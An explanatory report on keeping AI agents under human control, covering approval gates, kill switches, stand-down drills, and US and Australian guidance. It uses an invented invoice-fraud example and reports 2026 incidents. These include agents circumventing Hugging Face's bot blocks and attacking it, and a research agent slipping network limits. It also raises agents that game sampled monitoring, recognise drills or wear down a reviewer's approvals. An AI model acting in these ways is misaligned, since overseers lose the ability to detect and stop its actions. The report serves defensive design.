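Outsiders can respond faster if they know whose agent they are dealing with. In A2A, an agent identifies itself with a public file called an agent card, which specification.website's *A2A agent cards* describes. The card must give the agent's name, version, skills and address, but the name of the organisation behind it and a digital signature are optional. Without a signature, a fraudster can publish a card in Brandt's name. Even a signature only establishes who issued the card, and the agent may not behave as the card describes.

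Most websites have no agent card to look at. They receive a web request, which usually includes the name of the program that sent it, but any program can send any name. A signed web request is harder to fake:

1. The company creates a pair of keys. It keeps the secret key outside the sandbox and publishes the other on its own website.
2. When the agent requests a page, the harness uses the secret key to sign the destination, the time and an expiry time. It adds the signature to the request, along with a reference to the published key.
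3. The receiving site fetches the published key and checks the signature. The expiry time limits how long somebody could reuse a copied request.
4. The site applies its own rules, for instance that this company's agents may read the price list but not submit forms.

HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from 2024, defines a format for signing web requests. A valid signature shows that the request came from somebody with the signing company's key, but not which employee started the agent or whether a hidden instruction has misled it. Dey and Viradecha say it is unresolved whether an agent from one platform can prove its identity and reputation on another.

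Operators have reasons not to identify their agents. A site that recognises an agent may block it. During the July incident, Hugging Face turned some agents away as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server, and a number of them began looking for ways around this. Sites that refuse all automated visitors also block legitimate shopping and research agents. Identification can also reveal business secrets, since a supplier that sees a company's agent checking its prices every hour may raise them. An agent that works in an employee's browser uses her login and looks to the site like the employee, often because nobody has thought about the difference. Neither protocol requires identification, as MCP only recommends that clients identify themselves and A2A makes the signature optional.

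A site therefore can't conclude that an unsigned request comes from a person. Signatures are useful mainly for recognising agents whose operators want to cooperate, and sites could encourage that by giving signed agents better access than anonymous ones. Signatures would have done little against the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because those agents left by a route where no harness signed requests. Signing has almost no downside for the payment agent, because it visits a handful of suppliers who already know the company. If it misbehaves on Brandt's website, Brandt will know whom to contact.

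## Keeping people in control as agents run longer

The clerk herself approved the false payment to Brandt. The payment software held it for her decision because it was above €25,000, and she could have refused it with one click. To control an agent, a person needs to know what it is doing and have enough skill to judge what she sees. She also needs time to respond, the authority to intervene and a working way to do so. The clerk had the time, authority and means to stop the payment, and she knew that a supplier's change of bank calls for a phone call. But her screen didn't show the account number, so she didn't know there was a change to check.

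Longer runs make this harder. The clerk can follow a batch that lasts 17 minutes, but an agent that works for three days may take thousands of steps. Anyone who checks on it on the last day has to reconstruct the earlier steps before she can judge the next one. If the agent made a mistake on the first day, correcting it may mean throwing away two days of work, which makes it very tempting to let the mistake pass.

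### Five levels of autonomy

Engineers have long used scales to describe how people and machines divide work. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea equipment remotely. For AI agents, it adopts a newer scale that Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). The scale has five levels, each defined by the user's role. The last column applies the levels to the payment agent.

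| Level | User's role | What the user can do | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plan and direct all the work | The clerk pays the invoices, and the agent looks up orders when she asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edit the plan, share the work, take over at any time | The agent handles routine invoices and the clerk handles odd ones |
| 3 | Consultant | Give advice, pause the agent, request changes | The agent runs the batch and asks which order an unclear invoice belongs to |
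| 4 | Approver | Resolve problems the agent can't, approve important actions | The agent pays small invoices alone and requests approval for large ones |
| 5 | Observer | Read the log, use an emergency off switch | The agent pays everything |

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far developers design an agent to work without its user. They treat this as a choice separate from the agent's capability, so a very capable model can run at level 2. The company can also mix levels, for instance by letting the agent read orders at level 5 but change the supplier register only at level 1.

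Level 4 suits work with many small decisions, where an occasional error does little damage. Feng and colleagues concede that the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They find level 5 easier to justify in a closed environment, or where the material is so complex that a user's intervention would make the result worse.

Feng and colleagues point out that level 4 and level 5 agents carry similar risks if a user can release an action with a single approval.

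They also propose a way to measure an agent's level. Evaluators first run it on a set of tasks without help, then add approvals, then advice, and so on until it reaches a chosen success rate. The company would then know how much help the agent needs to finish a batch. The agent may need much more supervision than that, because it can pay genuine invoices for months without help and still act on the first convincing forgery.

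### Approval gates and the people behind them

An approval gate is a point at which an action waits until a person allows it. The work adds up quickly. Suppose 40 agents each make 12 requests an hour and a careful decision takes two minutes:

```
40 agents × 12 requests     = 480 requests an hour
480 requests × 2 minutes    = 960 minutes of review
960 minutes / 60            = 16 reviewers, without breaks
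```

If the agents run day and night, the company needs about 67 people working 40 hours a week. If it assigns one person instead, she has 7.5 seconds per request, which is enough time to click but not to look up an order.

Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of the requests for approval they get from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent proceed without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40%.

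A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. The payment agent enters about 12,000 payments a year, of which two are false, so a clerk who approves everything without looking makes the right decision 99.98% of the time. Her employer needs to know how many false payments she refuses, and two a year are too few to measure that. The employer could add two invented false payments a month, which the payment software discards if she approves them. If she refuses 20 of the 24 in a year, she is probably still reading the payments before she decides. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of ordinary bags.

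Automatic approval may have grown because experienced users have learned which tasks are safe, or because they are tired of clicking. Programmers can usually undo an agent's changes to their code, so their habits are a poor guide to how people should approve payments.

The best way to reduce the load is to require approval for fewer actions. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in its internal use, because the agent could work freely within limits enforced by the operating system. In the example above, the same reduction would leave 77 requests an hour, which would need three reviewers instead of 16. But each remaining request would probably take longer than two minutes to review, since it would involve an action outside the sandbox.

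An approval gate also works only if its screen shows the reviewer the facts needed to judge the action. The clerk should see the account number, when it last changed and who changed it before any explanation from the agent, because an agent that has followed a fraudster's email will give a plausible reason for the payment.

Feng and colleagues leave open two problems that are harder to fix with a better screen. First, an agent may misjudge which actions are important enough to need approval. The company can avoid this by having the payment software decide which payments need approval. Second, a misaligned agent, meaning one that pursues aims its user doesn't share, might take advantage of a bored user and gradually get her to approve riskier actions. This is a reason to limit how many requests an agent may make in an hour.

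### Skills that fade with disuse

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people struggle to supervise automated systems. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to an operator, who must watch the machine and take over when it fails. But the operator's skill declines without practice, and the machine usually fails in unusual conditions that demand more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge also noted that even a highly motivated person cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens.

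She expected the problem to worsen with time, because the first people to supervise an automated plant had run it by hand and their successors would not have. The clerk knows that Brandt never bills in round numbers because she paid invoices for years before the company bought the agent, but her replacement may never have paid an invoice.

Recent studies support parts of this argument. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the drop.

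*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The programmers' situation is closer to that of the clerk's successor, who has yet to learn the skill.

Neither study covered people who supervise agents, so the evidence is indirect. Still, practice takes little time here. If the clerk pays one day's invoices by hand each month, at six minutes each, she spends only five hours on it. The company can include a few invented frauds to test how well she recognises them.

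### How control fails with people throughout the loop

Barrett and colleagues work through an invented example in which people are involved on every side of the AI system. A national intelligence agency has legal access to terrorism suspects' chats, and an AI agent reads them. When the agent detects a bomb plot, it alerts an intelligence officer. The system also stores the other chats.

In the control loop, the controllers are the staff who oversee the agent. They check samples of flagged and unflagged chats and compare the agent's alerts with plots they hear about from other sources. If the agent performs badly, they can rewrite its instructions, add or remove search terms, have people screen its alerts, or take it out of service.

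A plot can still go unnoticed. The staff may depend on the agent so heavily that they keep using it after seeing it make mistakes. They may miscalculate its error rate from the samples. If suspects switch to new code words, the staff may notice but need weeks to test and install an update, and the agent misses the new words until then. They may also take a faulty agent out of service and put it back too soon.

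A small random sample is unlikely to catch rare failures. If the agent reads 100,000 chats a day and misses three plots, staff who check 500 unflagged chats at random have about a 1.5% chance of finding any of the three that day. Barrett and colleagues describe a worse case, in which the agent can predict which chats the staff will sample and performs well only on those. The company should therefore draw the clerk's spot checks at random from the payment software's records, and never from a list the agent prepares.

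Human corrections can also do harm. In one scenario, an agent that monitors chats for signs of a plot has found better signs than the search terms its controllers chose. The controllers notice that it ignores some chats containing those terms and order it to flag them, which makes the system less safe. They have the authority and means to intervene, but they misunderstand how the system works.

Barrett and colleagues draw on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to explain how such weaknesses build up. After a long period without failures, organisations become complacent, and people's understanding of a system becomes outdated. When an accident happens, investigators tend to fix what triggered it and leave the organisation unchanged. The remedies are regular audits and a review whenever something changes. At the company, that includes telling the clerk before a new model or tool goes live.

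The example is a thought experiment with a single, simple control loop. It identifies ways to lose control, but it can't show how often each one happens.

### Where a stop takes effect

In September 2026, an OpenAI research agent reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its network restrictions. The technology news site CIOL reports that OpenAI's monitor raised an alert about 12 minutes later and that a reviewer acknowledged it within about three more minutes. The training run continued until about two and a half hours after the alert because staff were confused about whether the monitor should have stopped it automatically, which left nobody clearly responsible for stopping it.

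On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service for stopping research jobs. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out how it works:

1. A researcher's program registers its job with Control Room and receives a job number. A job that involves agents also needs an approved safety case, a reasoned argument that it is safe to run.
2. Whenever the program wants output from a model, it sends the job number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
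3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a person or a monitor has stopped the job, Control Room refuses permission and the engine produces no more output for it.

Raj reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026) that OpenAI placed the stop in the inference engines. It did so because researchers write many different programs and change them often, but only a few kinds of engine serve them all. With the stop in the engine, a job stops even if its own program has a bug.

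According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*, a job can keep making progress for up to 35 seconds after Control Room receives the order to stop. The delay comes from a cache, which temporarily stores earlier permissions so the system doesn't have to check every request again. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero. The payment agent could enter one or two payments in 35 seconds.

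Before those 35 seconds begin, someone has to detect the problem and decide to stop the run. If the reviewer in September had ordered a stop on acknowledging the alert, Control Room could have ended the run about 16 minutes after the agent's request. Instead, the run ended about two hours and 42 minutes after the request. Most of the extra time was due to confusion. Better software removes that confusion only if the company has also settled who gives the order to stop.

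Control Room covers OpenAI's internal research but not ChatGPT, for which the company has other ways to take models offline. OpenAI continuously checks for inference engines that skip the authorisation step, because Control Room could not reach a job running on one. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published an independent test of the system or figures on how often it has been used.

Other companies stop agents at different points. In November the security company CrowdStrike released a switch that cuts an agent off from its models at a gateway, which a company's AI traffic passes through. An administrator triggers the switch, and the system logs the action. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* reports that a way to stop the agent on its own machine was due "soon". EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain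 in Development* (2026) lists controls for machines, cloud systems and logins as unfinished. CrowdStrike (2026) also describes the release as a foundation for coordinated containment, so a buyer should find out which parts already work.

Microsoft's approach, announced in October, is to reduce what the agent may do. The three responses to a risky agent are blocking it from making changes, requiring a person to step in, and shutting it down (Bishop, *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents*, 2026). The mildest still lets the agent read company data (EconoTimes, *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks*, 2026). When a company restricts an employee's agent, the employee keeps her own access (Help Net Security, *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray*, 2026).

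Suspending only some of an agent's actions is useful because people hesitate to stop an agent completely when they are unsure. If the clerk can suspend payments while the agent keeps matching invoices to orders, a false alarm disrupts little work, so she will intervene sooner. But if the agent can still read prices, it can keep leaking them unless its outgoing messages are also blocked.

A company can also freeze the sandbox, which halts every program in it. Blycha and colleagues report that NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform, launched in September, can quarantine an agent that tries to leave its sandbox, using separate hardware. The separation matters because a program that has taken over the agent's machine could disable a switch located there.

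The table shows what each kind of stop can leave running.

| What the stop cuts | Example | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | OpenAI's Control Room | The job's own program, and anything the agent has already started |
| Access to the model | CrowdStrike's gateway | The harness and its programs, and any model the agent reaches without the gateway |
| Permissions | Microsoft's controls | The model, the harness, and any access the company hasn't withdrawn |
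| The sandbox | A frozen virtual machine | Tasks on other machines, and logins or messages the agent has passed on |

None of these controls can recall an email, retrieve copied data or reverse a payment that the bank has settled. The company's engineer should therefore first block new payments in the payment software. He can then cancel the agent's keys and freeze its machine. A single command should do all of this, so that he doesn't have to search through four control panels at night.

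### Time to change one's mind

A company can make a late stop more useful by delaying the irreversible part of each action. The payment queue already does this by holding payments until the bank collects them at four o'clock. The agent can save a reply to a supplier as a draft, and the register can mark a new account number as pending until the clerk has phoned. If someone finds a mistake in the meantime, they can delete the draft or cancel the payment.

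The delay has to cover the whole response:

```
delay ≥ time to detect + time to decide + time to stop
```

If an alert takes 30 minutes and the clerk needs an hour to reach the supplier, a two-hour hold is enough, but a hold that short would have expired before OpenAI stopped the September run. The queue also gives less protection than it seems to, because a payment the agent enters at 3:45 leaves 15 minutes later. The company should set a minimum hold and send late payments the next day.

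Holds are impractical for an agent that trades shares or answers customers on the phone. They also don't protect against outsiders reading information such as a price list, because that can't be undone.

The same caution applies to the controls themselves. A system that fails closed blocks actions when a control is down or gets no response. If Control Room goes down, the inference engines refuse all requests until it returns. The approval gate should work the same way and hold any payment that nobody has approved by four o'clock. If it released payments when nobody answered, a fraudster could get paid by sending an invoice on a public holiday.

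Stopping an agent has its own risks. If the engineer freezes the payment agent after it has entered a payment but before it has marked the order as paid, the order stays open, and the next batch may pay it again. The payment software's check for duplicates prevents that. When an agent that controls a server room's cooling is stopped, a plain thermostat has to take over. The company should decide what the safe state is before it needs to stop an agent.

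### Stand-down drills

A shutdown procedure may not work if nobody has tested it. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends stand-down drills, in which an organisation orders an agent to stop and then checks that the agent has stopped all activity and can no longer access systems. The article, aimed mainly at national security and critical infrastructure, recommends withholding access to systems until agents pass these drills.

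The article also refers to being sure that agents will "obey an order to stop". Its definition of the drill is the better standard because, as the article acknowledges, an order to stop does little if the agent can keep using its tools.

At the company, the engineer could run a drill on an ordinary afternoon with test payments:

1. He starts the payment agent and the purchasing agent together and gives the stop order at a moment the clerk doesn't expect.
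2. He records the time of the order and the time of each agent's last action.
3. He tries the agents' keys to see whether the order database and the payment software still accept them.
4. He looks for programs, scheduled tasks and unsent messages that the agents have left behind.
5. He waits an hour to see whether anything starts again.

The last step needs both agents because the purchasing agent may notice that an order is still unpaid and send a new approval, which starts another payment run. A drill with the payment agent alone would miss this. For the same reason, the article says agents must be tested as a team, citing the Hugging Face attack.

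Drills are better at finding faults than at proving reliability. After 20 drills without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. An agent might also recognise a drill and behave differently, which is another reason to check the keys and the running programs instead of the agent's reply.

### Approving everything or supervising by exception

Instead of approving each action, people can supervise by exception, letting the agent work alone until a monitor detects something suspicious and alerts them. OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model works this way. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see when the monitor had intervened, so that someone who joins partway through has a chance of understanding what happened.

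Experienced users of Claude Code seem to shift on their own from approving each action in advance toward watching the agent and stepping in. Anthropic found that they interrupt it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, even though they auto-approve actions more often. This may be a sensible use of their attention, but the figures don't show whether they step in at the right moments.

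The table compares the arrangements for the payment agent in euros. It is based on 12,000 payments a year, including two of €40,000 each to false accounts, and a clerk who costs €40 an hour. The monitor flags nine in ten false payments, and the clerk recognises nine in ten of those flagged. The monitor also raises 125 false alarms, which take five minutes each. The last row is based on 240 payments a year to new or changed accounts and ten minutes for each phone call.

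| Arrangement | Clerk's time | Fraud losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every payment in two minutes, catches nine in ten | €16,000 | €8,000 | €24,000 |
| Approves every payment in 30 seconds, catches half | €4,000 | €40,000 | €44,000 |
| Checks only what the monitor flags | €400 | €15,200 | €15,600 |
| Phones the supplier about every new or changed account, catches nine in ten | €1,600 | €8,000 | €9,600 |

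Having the clerk approve every payment takes a lot of her time if she does it well and is worse if she doesn't. A narrow gate works best because it requires her approval only for the few payments where a person can find out something the software can't. But it only protects against false accounts. A monitor may also detect an inflated invoice or a kind of fraud nobody has thought of, so the company should have both.

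The same division works for other agents. A person should approve actions that are rare, hard to reverse and possible for her to check, such as adding a payee or publishing a file. Supervision by exception is better for frequent actions that she can undo. It is almost the only option for an agent that takes a thousand steps a day, because nobody will read a thousand requests carefully. Legal duties of human oversight may require approval in some cases regardless of the burden.

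Supervision by exception has two serious weaknesses. The first is that it depends on the monitor to detect problems. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga makes this criticism of kill switches in general. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, he compares them to a brake that doesn't tell the driver when to press it. The second is that it leaves a person with the job Bainbridge warned about, doing little for weeks and then having to make a difficult decision quickly.

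Microsoft uses AI agents to do most of the monitoring of other agents. The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises* describes agents that supervise every action of other agents and respond in real time, within limits set by security staff. This solves the problem of speed, but the staff still need the same knowledge and practice as before to judge whether the supervising agents work properly.

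Someone also has to be available when the monitor raises an alert. If the payment agent's batch is paused at 2 a.m., it can wait until the clerk starts at eight. An agent that runs a factory or a hospital's bed planning cannot stay paused that long, so its operator has to pay for a night shift of people who know the work well enough to take over.

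## Why these choices are neglected, and what official guidance now asks for

Sandboxes, narrow permissions and off switches are old ideas, and many of them cost little. Yet companies that sell AI agents publish little about whether their products have them, and security testers still find agents without them.

### What the makers of agents disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what the makers of 30 prominent agents had made public by 31 December 2025. It covers general-purpose products that anyone can obtain and set up without programming, and that either attract wide public interest or come from a major developer. Twelve are chat assistants with tools, five work mainly in a browser or on the user's own device, and 13 are platforms that businesses use to build agents.

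The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent (1,350 in total) using documentation, websites, papers and demonstrations, but did not test how the agents behaved. A second person reviewed every entry, and the companies had four weeks to correct mistakes. Only 23% replied, and four gave substantive comments.

| What the public information shows | Agents, of 30 |
|---|---|
| Sandboxing or a virtual machine | 9 |
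| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A stable name and network addresses by which websites can recognise the agent | 7 |
| Detailed traces of the agent's actions | 10 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice at the usage limit | 12 |
| No results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information about testing by outsiders | 23 |

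Four of the agents work autonomously with no documented way to stop them. Six present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, and only ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests.

Safety is the least documented subject. Staufer and colleagues found nothing public for 135 of 240 entries on safety (56%), compared with 17% of all entries. The share was highest for the business platforms, at 66%, which a company would probably use to build a payment agent. Agents on these platforms often start automatically when an email arrives. Seven of the 13 platforms describe guardrails the customer can set up, but no sandboxing. On some, the customer can only stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment, so a clerk worried about one payment would have to halt every other agent too.

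The index predates the 2026 incidents. It also leaves out agents that companies build for themselves and those that AI developers use internally, and several of the incidents began with such agents.

### What testers find

A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission in order to find weaknesses. Over six months, NVIDIA's red team tested agents ranging from simple coding tools to assistants that run all day. When the team managed to exploit an agent, it usually found the same faults, whichever harness the agent used. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published in July 2026, lists four:

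- Too many people could use the agent. Some agents held individual employees' logins but took requests from any authorised user of the internal network.
- The agent had a tool that could run any program.
- Nothing limited the agent's outgoing network traffic.
- Passwords and keys were in plain text where the agent could read them.

The payment agent would have the first fault if any employee could message it and get it to enter a payment.

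Fixing one of these faults makes an attack harder but doesn't make up for the others. Where network limits were tight, the testers had to do everything through the agent, which made their attacks slower and less reliable. They could still often get the agent to reveal its keys in conversation.

NVIDIA's list is a good guide to what a company should check first, but NVIDIA doesn't give the number of agents it tested or the share that failed, so readers can't tell how common each fault is. One of the sandboxes it recommends is also its own.

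Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tried to grade agents more systematically in *AgentStripes*. Their method rates 40 capabilities of one released version of an agent, such as limiting the length of a run and protecting its secrets, and converts the ratings into a level from 0 to 7. They applied it to 30 public Python projects, using only code and documentation. Levels above 2 require evidence from actual runs, so no project could score higher than 2. Seventeen projects reached level 1 and one reached level 2. The other 12 received no level because the input to the AI models judging them lacked necessary files.

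These low levels are not evidence of neglect. Naik and colleagues revised their rules after seeing the first results, and they say the findings describe their method, not the quality of the projects. 27 of 30 levels stayed the same when the judges saw the same evidence again, but only 11 of 22 did when the researchers changed the evidence. The method is still useful to buyers because it rates a capability separately from the strength of the evidence for it. For example, a recorded run in which a stop button worked is much better evidence than a vendor's manual that describes the button.

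### Why builders overlook these choices

Safety tests and legal thresholds mostly apply to models. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A 2026 US executive order set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to advanced models 30 days before releasing them to others. According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), a classified benchmark will determine which models qualify. Neither the EU threshold nor the US scheme would identify a badly built payment agent that uses an old model. Research has a similar gap. Of 103 agent benchmarks that Naik and colleagues collected, a rough keyword search linked only eight to authorisation and 11 to actions with serious consequences.

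Testing models makes sense because nearly all the agents in the index use GPT, Claude or Gemini. Tests of these three model families are therefore relevant to most of the market, while every deployment has its own tools and permissions. Ziosi and colleagues add that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature for systems whose abilities depend on their tools and surroundings. This is why few outsiders examine a harness, but its builder could still add a sandbox before anyone tests it.

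Responsibility is also split between companies. On HubSpot's Breeze platform, a business customer fills in a template to create an agent, HubSpot runs the platform, and OpenAI supplies the model. Staufer and colleagues point out that the platform can't anticipate every use and the customer can't inspect the model. In the invoice example, the model provider might leave payment checks to the harness builder, who leaves them to the company, which assumes the product includes them. Responsibility can be just as unclear inside one company. Ben Beath of the technology consultancy Avanade has a rule that no agent goes live without a named person to contact if it breaks. He told IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI* that often no one can really say who that person is.

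But a split between companies can't explain every failure, because some occurred where one company controlled everything. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI ran the model, the harness and the network, and still left a shared server open to its agents.

Safeguards can also add expense and make agents slower and less useful. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, and strict data rules halved the number of tasks an agent completed on one benchmark. Weak designs can also save work. Many harnesses include a tool that runs any command because it spares the builder from writing a separate tool for each job. But these trade-offs are a poor explanation for leaving out the simplest safeguards. Restricting an agent to a list of authorised users takes little time and does not make it less useful to them.

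Who bears the cost matters more. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four AI developers disclosed between July and October 2026. About half involved an outside party. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer €10,000 a year and prevents €80,000 of harm, of which the developer would bear a tenth. The developer would save €8,000 by installing it and so lose €2,000 overall, although everyone together would gain €70,000. The company with the payment agent has a better incentive because it would lose its own money.

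Many builders think they already have a control because they have instructed the model to avoid dangerous actions. NVIDIA reports that its testers encountered this protection most often, sometimes with a second model checking the first. Both depend on a model's judgment, and the testers defeated them on several systems. This explanation for the neglect has the most direct evidence, since the testers saw what builders had relied on.

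This mistake is easy to make because instructions do change what a model usually does, as OpenAI found when it changed its models' harness and instructions after the Hugging Face attack. Suppose the payment agent fails to follow "never pay a new account" in one of every hundred attempts on average. A builder who tests it ten times has a 90% chance of seeing no failure and may reasonably conclude that the instruction works. A fraudster who tries a hundred times has a 63% chance of getting paid at least once, even if he learns nothing from his failures.

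A missing safeguard usually goes unnoticed until something goes wrong. The payment agent can pay invoices correctly for a year with a login that gives it far more access than it needs. Even after an incident, the logs may be gone before anyone confirms what happened. According to TechRadar, Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, while many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. *Agent Security RFI*, a response to a US government request for comments, warned that companies might adopt agents unchecked until a serious breach forced a disruptive correction. This is largely what happened in mid-2026, when developers tightened their controls after the incidents. But noticing a problem does not always prevent an incident. OpenAI's staff saw the agents' message board twice before the attack on Hugging Face.

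Competition is a common explanation, but the evidence for it is less direct. The final US executive order cut the review period for new models to 30 days, from 90 in an earlier draft. David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser, welcomed the change because developers could comply without delaying releases. "In the AI race, every day counts," he wrote. Concern about release dates seems to have influenced this safety measure, but that doesn't show that any builder left out a sandbox to release sooner.

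Competition can also favour safety if buyers ask for it. Only five of the 30 agents in the index had no documented compliance standards, such as the security certificates that business customers often request, while ten had no documented safety framework. If customers also asked how an agent is isolated and how quickly it stops, vendors would have a commercial reason to answer.

### How much of the neglect is real

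A company may have safeguards that it doesn't disclose, perhaps to keep the details from attackers or to share them only with paying customers. Staufer and colleagues therefore distinguish "none found" from "none", and their count of nine agents with sandboxing is best read as a minimum. A customer who can't find out whether an agent has a sandbox still has to plan as if it had none.

Much of this is also ordinary security practice. The experts IT Brew interviewed recommend logs, least privilege, sandboxes, monitoring, an inventory of agents and gradual introduction. Meghan Hollis, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, says a company can build a sandbox from network separation and firewall rules it already knows how to use, because "we've been doing this for decades."

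She is largely right about the faults NVIDIA found, which all have familiar remedies. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish problems where people agree on the answer but don't carry it out from those where the science is unsettled or established risk management doesn't fit. An agent that takes requests from the whole internal network is a problem of the first kind.

Some familiar security advice fails with agents. Guides often tell programmers to pass keys to a program through settings held in memory, so that nobody can find them on the disk. NVIDIA considers this reasonable when a company runs only its own code on the machine, but an agent that can run commands can read those settings.

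In May 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, held a workshop on incidents involving AI with more than 400 participants, who identified similar gaps. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, they noted that ordinary monitoring of networks, machines and logins may miss prompt injection. Disconnecting one machine may not stop an agent that has access to many services. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce an incident, because an AI system can respond differently under similar conditions.

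The leading developers have also shown that they will accept delays. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work after incidents in 2026, as did AISI, so these organisations do not seem indifferent to the problem. But they are few and well funded, and they were responding to public failures, so their conduct is little evidence of how the business platforms in the index behave.

### The ten US practices

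On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training or testing AI agents. The document's title uses the term "super intelligence" because a recent executive order tells US agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, so the term is not a claim about how capable the agents are.

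The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations whose AI agents work on long tasks with little supervision. The table is based on a summary that lawyers published in the National Law Review.

| Practice | Main advice | Design choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Least privilege, single-use machines, a network allowlist behind a monitored gateway, limits on copying weights and on running models unmonitored | Hosting, isolation, permissions |
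| 2. Readiness | Drills, outside auditors, and a risk assessment that leaders accept before a run starts | Human control |
| 3. Detection | Monitor the model, harness, machine and network, and place decoys that reveal an agent outside its limits | Monitoring |
| 4. Protection of monitors | Keep agents away from monitors and logs, and test the monitors by attacking them | Monitoring, records |
| 5. Evidence | Keep time-stamped logs that resist tampering, including rejected tool calls | Records |
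| 6. Shutdown | Stop affected runs automatically, pause similar agents, cancel credentials and close hidden channels | Human control, permissions, channels |
| 7. Recovery | Rebuild from clean copies and check that the new controls would have caught the incident | Isolation, monitoring |
| 8. Affected parties | Notify them, even if they were not the final target | Reporting only |
| 9. Government | Meet reporting duties and share further details voluntarily | Reporting only |
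| 10. The public | Publish information where appropriate | Reporting only |

The advice on technical controls is based on the useful assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in their surroundings. A builder who expects this will not rely on a prompt to control them. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies also recommend a shutdown policy for when a monitor is down or has been tampered with, so that the system fails closed.

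The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits. They count prompt injection as an instruction because an adversary gave it. The Brandt fraud would not qualify, since the purchasing agent followed instructions in a fraudster's email.

Existing definitions of an incident may not fit this case either. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that these definitions don't suit an authorised agent that causes harm. The company would still report the fraud to its bank and the police, but it might be missing from statistics on AI incidents. NIST may close this gap. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering a separate part of its main incident guide for misuse,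 malfunction and other unintended actions, and plans to examine how logging should change.

TechRadar criticises the detection advice for leaving out logins and access tokens, which an agent in daily use relies on for most of its work. This omission is serious for the payment agent, because its false payments show up in the payment software's log but not in network traffic. TechRadar also objects that the practices offer little to outside organisations that agents attack. That is true, though advice for AI developers can protect those organisations by preventing attacks.

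Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the practices to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. If they are right, a company that ignored the voluntary advice could see it quoted in a lawsuit or an insurer's questionnaire.

### Australian and allied guidance

Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, published its own advice, *Securing AI testing environments*, on 12 November 2026. It is for organisations that test the cyber skills of AI models and agents or try them out for cyber defence. It focuses on tests where an agent can run code or use credentials and networks, or where the model runs with reduced safeguards.

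The agency recommends working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. Credentials should be short-lived and easy to revoke. Operators should test the emergency shutdown, be able to isolate systems, and use what they learn from incidents to improve later tests. The guidance also covers monitoring. The agency warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, the mistake NVIDIA's testers found most often.

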